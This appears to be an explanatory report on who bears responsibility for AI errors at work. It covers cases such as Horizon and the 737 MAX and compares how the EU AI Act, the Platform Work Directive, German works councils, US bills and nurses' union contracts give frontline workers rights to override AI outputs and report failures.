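The Kenwood principal had more control than the branch managers did. District rules called for administrators to work with the central safety office, and the principal sent for an officer before learning what that office had decided. But school officials said afterwards that Omnilert had worked as intended. By that standard, the system did not fail when it mistook a snack for a gun, and the people who respond to such an alert are to blame for any harm that follows.

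Safety investigators sometimes use a substitution test to separate personal mistakes from system faults. They consider whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same thing. Hundreds of branch managers had the same trouble with Horizon, so the fault was unlikely to lie with each of them. Likewise, two trained crews lost control of the MAX. At Kenwood, fifteen people received the alert and only the principal is known to have acted on it after the cancellation, which suggests a personal mistake. But the others may have seen the cancellation or ignored both texts.

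With Timpani, a crumple zone could form before anyone is hurt. HCA says that nursing leaders make the final decisions, and Palantir has stressed that its customers are responsible for their own decisions. If a patient died on an understaffed shift, these statements would point to a nursing leader as the person responsible. Whether that was fair would depend on whether the leader could have changed the schedule.

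### When workers were wrong, or had a say and it did not help

These cases are well known because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often harm follows when organisations ignore or exclude workers. Suppose organisations introduce 1,000 systems and consult workers about only 100 of them. If 5% of systems fail either way, there will be 45 failures without consultation and 5 with it. A researcher who studied only the failures would find no consultation in 90% of them, even though consultation made no difference. To measure the effect of consultation, researchers would have to choose systems when organisations adopt them and follow the successes as well as the failures.

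Boeing did listen to its test pilots when they found in 2016 that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Engineers responded by letting MCAS act at low speeds and move the stabiliser about four times as far, *The New York Times* reported in 2019. Both crashes involved this version. The test pilots were right about how the aircraft handled, but the fix made a sensor failure much more dangerous. Consulting people about one part of a system does not help much if nobody tells them how the rest of it can fail.

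Central staff are sometimes right when the person closer to the scene is wrong. The reviewers who rightly cancelled the Kenwood alert worked in the district's and the county's central offices, while the principal ran the school. People who blame a computer can also be wrong. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 Horizon convictions in April 2021, it upheld three others because it found that those cases had not depended on Horizon's data. The Post Office dismissed its managers' reports without a proper investigation. It should have checked each one before deciding whether to accept it.

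Groups of workers can also be wrong about safety. In the 1970s the main US pilots' union argued that new, more automated airliners still needed a third crew member in the cockpit. A presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two were enough. Airlines have flown with two ever since, and accident rates have fallen greatly. Better aircraft and training explain much of the fall, so it does not prove that a third person would add nothing. A third pilot may have saved everyone on board the flight from Bali, but an airline deciding whether to pay for one would also have to consider the millions of flights that land safely with two.

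## Whom laws and labor contracts put in charge of oversight

Laws and labor contracts can help a frontline worker who doubts an AI system's output. How much they help depends on whom her employer must consult before deploying the system, whom the rules name as overseer, whether she can override an output without penalty, and where her report of a failure goes. The European Union has the most detailed rules on these points, but most do not apply yet.

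### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, such as hospitals, which use them. Its rules on human oversight cover only the systems it classes as high-risk, and the EU postponed those rules in July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage and some software that allocates work, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt unless someone changes their design significantly. The software in the gentamicin case would probably count as a medical device, so a private hospital could install it in 2027 and stay outside these rules for years.

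Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". In the invented hospital, that person is the approving doctor. The deployer chooses the overseer, who does not have to see the patient. Green wants evidence that overseers actually catch errors, but Article 26 does not require it.

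These duties do not cover the nurse unless the hospital assigns her to oversight. Article 4, on AI literacy, might cover her anyway. It has applied since February 2025 and covers staff who operate or use AI systems of any risk level. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that these staff knew enough about AI. Since the 2026 amendments, organisations must still promote this knowledge but no longer have to ensure a specific level of it, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados. Even this weaker duty may not cover a nurse who acts on approved orders and never opens the AI tool.

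Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before making them subject to a high-risk system, but not to consult them. The words "subject to" fit software that allocates workers' shifts better than software that drafts orders for patients. The Act also does not expressly bar employers from disciplining a worker who rejects an output, whether or not she is the designated overseer.

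### Where a report can stop

Articles 26 and 73 create a chain for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems:

| Step | What the AI Act requires | How the report can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Worker to deployer | No specific procedure | The worker fixes the problem and moves on, or a manager treats it as a one-off |
| Deployer to provider | Immediate notice of a serious incident, followed by notice to the authority | The deployer blames the worker or decides that the harm was not serious |
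| Provider to authority | A report within 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider finds no link between the system and the harm |

The deployer has to notify both the provider and the authority, so the provider alone cannot conceal an incident. But both notifications depend on the first step, for which the Act sets no procedure.

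The definition of a serious incident is a bigger obstacle. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An error that a worker catches in time normally causes none of these. In the earlier example of layered defenses, an AI system made 200 wrong orders a month and 12 reached patients. If a quarter of those did serious harm, the authority could expect at most three reports a month, and it would learn even less about the system if staff caught more of the errors.

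A caught error can also be reported in other ways. Deployers must monitor high-risk systems and pass relevant information to the provider, which must collect and analyse it. If a hospital has reason to think that a system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the system. Somebody would first have to recognise one old weight as a sign of a general fault. The Post Office failed to recognise its managers' complaints as such a sign.

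Medical devices mostly follow separate EU rules, which are better on this point because they count an incident as serious if it might have led to serious harm. The gentamicin order could therefore qualify even though the nurse stopped it. The manufacturer could still argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the software used the latest weight on file, as its designers intended. The rules also require governments to encourage health workers to report suspected incidents directly to the authorities, which would let a nurse bypass both the hospital and the manufacturer.

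EU law also protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act. But a wrong dose is not necessarily a breach, and a nurse is unlikely to know whether it is one.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who get their work through an app or website, such as delivery riders. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers and involve the representatives in the evaluation. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

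The directive requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee these systems and to give those people the authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this job. The AI Act lacks this explicit protection, which covers the platform's overseers but not its riders. The clause does not protect a rider who refuses when the app sends her down a flooded road. She can ask the platform to explain and review a decision about her, and it must answer a request for review within two weeks. The directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put workers' health and safety at risk.

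The EU's Platform Work Directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. It is not yet clear how many countries met the deadline. In August, Szabová described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech rules to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany was still drafting its law in May (DLA Piper, *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*, 2026). In countries that are late, workers generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company.

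### German works councils

German employees elect works councils to represent them at their workplace. An employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI and discuss how it will affect the work. Since 2021 the law has mentioned AI by name, and a council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

Councils have a stronger right over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The employer may not introduce it until the council agrees or a conciliation board settles the matter. Courts interpret this right broadly, so it would probably cover order-drafting software that logged which nurse had questioned which order. A council could use this leverage to negotiate a written right to override and a route for reporting errors.

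A German works council's right to veto software depends on whether the software can monitor staff, not on whether it could hurt a patient. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The employer could not see what they did there, so the works council had no veto. The law that grants this right does not apply to hospitals that public authorities or churches run directly, although their staff have other forms of representation.

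### American laws and bills

The United States has no national equivalent of these rules. States have been more active, but few of their laws deal with workers who disagree with AI. In the first half of 2026, 20 states enacted 29 laws on AI in health care, out of more than 280 bills, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Many concern chatbots, insurers, or requirements to tell people they are dealing with AI. Maryland, for example, bars insurers' software from replacing health workers' judgment in coverage decisions, the American Medical Association reports. A Washington State law that took effect in June bars AI tools from presenting themselves as nurses, according to the Washington State Nurses Association (2026).

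California came close to enacting a full right to override when its legislature passed AB 2575, a bill sponsored by the California Nurses Association and the state's labor federation. An April version, described in the California State Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), would have required health facilities to tell direct-care staff that they were "authorized to override the output" of decision software when their professional judgment called for it. Capitol Weekly reported that the bill would also have protected these staff from retaliation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy (2026).

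On the same day, Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a new law that ensures "doctors and licensed providers" can use their own judgment when AI is involved in care. Its summary of that law does not include protection from retaliation. Another new law forbids employers to rely only on AI when they discipline or fire someone. A hospital therefore could not fire a nurse just because its software had flagged her overrides, but a manager who reviewed the flag and agreed with it might still fire her.

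The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would go further by requiring employers to let health professionals override AI "in a timely manner" when they judge it appropriate for the patient and it is within their scope of practice. Employers could not fire them, give them a worse schedule or mark them down in a review for doing so, and could face a penalty of up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. Employers would also have to review staff feedback about wrong or biased outputs and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers.

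The committee would not meet before the day the employer adopted the system, so staff would have no guaranteed say in choosing it. The employer would have to read their feedback but would not have to pass it on to the developer. Two senators introduced the bill in October 2025, and LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) shows no action since it went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced.

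The gentamicin case also exposes a gap in bills like this one. A doctor had approved the order by the time the nurse saw it, so her employer could say that she had refused a doctor's order rather than an AI output. Nurses already have a professional duty to question orders they think are unsafe. But a law meant to protect people who catch AI errors should state that it still applies after someone else has approved the output.

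### Nurses' contracts

Some American nurses have gained contract rights that they could not get from legislators. These contracts mostly give them a say over new technology, a right to use their own judgment, or both.

The contract that University of California nurses ratified in November 2025, which runs until January 2030, gives them a central role in "selecting, designing, and validating new technology", the Daily Bruin (2025) reports. Nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital in New York won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it, according to Pat Kane, their union's executive director. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that the union at Mission Hospital, an HCA hospital in North Carolina, says its 2024 contract prevents the use of AI without the union's approval. If the union is right, Mission's nurses have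 a veto that the nurses who complain about Timpani elsewhere in HCA lack.

Enforcing these rights can be slow. Under the University of California (2026) contract, only the union can take a dispute to arbitration, and an arbitrator can at most restore the pay, benefits or rights a nurse has lost. That may not include ordering the university to fix software.

Kaiser Permanente negotiated a more detailed arrangement in 2025 with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its workers. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks and described them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). The main dispute was over how early to involve workers. The unions wanted a role from the moment someone defines the problem that AI is meant to solve. Managers doubted this was feasible because some plans are confidential and many parts of Kaiser choose technology.

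Kaiser and its unions settled on a task force of five union and five management members to discuss AI projects that affect more than one of Kaiser's regional markets. More than 3,500 existing teams of workers and managers can propose ideas. A nurse could report a recurring fault to the task force or a team, but the task force can only make recommendations. The agreement also calls for "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", but it does not specify who decides what is appropriate or protect the person who intervenes. Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, although Kochan had presented the unions and Kaiser with a framework for worker involvement before the talks began.

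AI was one of the issues in a nurses' strike in New York City in early 2026. More than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian went back to work after 93% of those voting approved a new contract in February, HealthDay (2026) reported. *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses' strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026), an article on a socialist website hostile to the union, reports that the contract allows a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation to use her clinical judgment. If AI directly reduces the number of employees, the two sides "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". Schreiber points out that this clause promises only discussion and does not guarantee jobs.

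The dispute over layoffs at Montefiore, another hospital in the strike, shows how easily such language can be contested. In July the union accused Montefiore of breaking its new contract by planning to replace 12 nurses with AI-powered software, according to the New York State Nurses Association's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026). These nurses argue with insurers over coverage, and one of their demands was that a licensed nurse keep the final review. Montefiore denies replacing them with the software.

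Other contracts have provisions that are harder to judge. Interlochen Public Radio (2026) reports that nurses at Munson Medical Center in Michigan ratified a contract in June that their union says has "guardrails on AI and technology". Employers can also refuse such provisions. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a proposal made in talks with an academic union, would let the university use AI "in its sole discretion" and let the union raise concerns with a committee. Most American nurses have no union contract.

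### The dispute over a right to override

Employers have good reasons to resist a broad right to override AI. They often buy it so that similar patients get similar care, and overrides bring back some of the variation in care. People also reject a lot of correct output, as the Allegheny hotline workers did. If a nurse wrongly withholds an antibiotic, an employer who cannot penalise her may find it hard to stop her from doing it again.

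The trouble with penalties is that they also discourage correct overrides. Let *d* be the harm from delaying a correct order, *h* the harm prevented by stopping a wrong one, and *f* the personal cost the nurse expects if she turns out to be mistaken. If she weighs all three, she will stop an order only when the probability *p* that it is wrong satisfies

$$p > \frac{d + f}{d + f + h}$$

Suppose *d* is 1 and *h* is 49. Without a penalty, she stops any order with more than a 2% chance of being wrong, which is best for patients. If she fears a reprimand and counts it as 10, the threshold rises to 11/60, or about 18%. She would then give a drug even if she thought there was a one in ten chance that the dose was wrong. Blaming her for errors she misses would instead lower the threshold, and she would stop too many good orders.

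An employer can protect workers from punishment and still review their decisions. If a nurse's overrides are usually wrong, the hospital can show her the results and retrain her. The Right to Override Act might make this harder, because it would bar employers from sharing data about an individual's overrides except in a few situations, such as malpractice cases. That would protect nurses from surveillance, but it could also keep a hospital from learning whose overrides are usually right. The bail studies suggest that some people's overrides are right much more often than others'.

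Developers are more concerned about liability. They can argue that a clinician who ignores an obvious error should share the blame, and that having to pay for other people's mistakes would force developers to raise prices or withdraw useful tools. But a developer that relies on human review knows that reviewers miss errors, and if it can escape liability whenever one does, the worker is in a moral crumple zone. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), AB 2575 would have stopped developers from claiming that a worker's failure to override the AI absolved them. On a narrow reading, a court could still have divided the blame among the developer, the hospital and the worker.

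Workers have their own reason to want a clause that limits the developer's defense. Once a nurse has a legal right to override the AI, a lawyer can ask why she didn't use it. Without the limit, that right could leave her more exposed than before.

A narrower right would let workers pause an AI output on a suspicion, without penalty, and get a prompt second opinion. This would answer some of the employers' objections, because the treatment stays unchanged until a doctor decides. It works less well when nobody answers the phone or when waiting is dangerous, so a hospital would need to set a time limit and name a second person to call.

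### Which workers the rules reach

| Rule | Consulted before deployment | Named overseer | Override without penalty | Where a worker's report goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nobody, though employers must inform workers subject to a high-risk system | People the deployer assigns | Overseers need authority, but have no express protection | No set route inside the workplace |
| Platform Work Directive | Workers' representatives | People the platform assigns | Yes for overseers, no for riders | To the platform, as a request to review a decision |
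| German works council law | The works council | Nobody | Only if the council negotiates it | To the works council |
| Right to Override Act (not passed) | Nobody | Nobody | Yes, for health professionals | To the employer, which must review it |
| Kaiser agreement | Union members of an advisory task force | Nobody | No express protection | To the task force or a local team |

The two EU laws give powers to a designated overseer, while the people who first notice a failure get mainly information or a review. Works councils and union contracts come closer to giving those people such powers, but the results depend on bargaining power. The Right to Override Act would protect the largest group of frontline workers, but it has not advanced. California's new law on professional judgment may also cover nurses if they count as licensed providers and receive the AI's advice directly.

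A hospital can assign oversight to the nurses who give the drugs without waiting for better laws, because nothing in the AI Act prevents it. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a hospital that did this would have to give those nurses training, authority and support. They would also need enough time for the job. If the hospital gave them only the title, it would just shift the blame for failures onto them.
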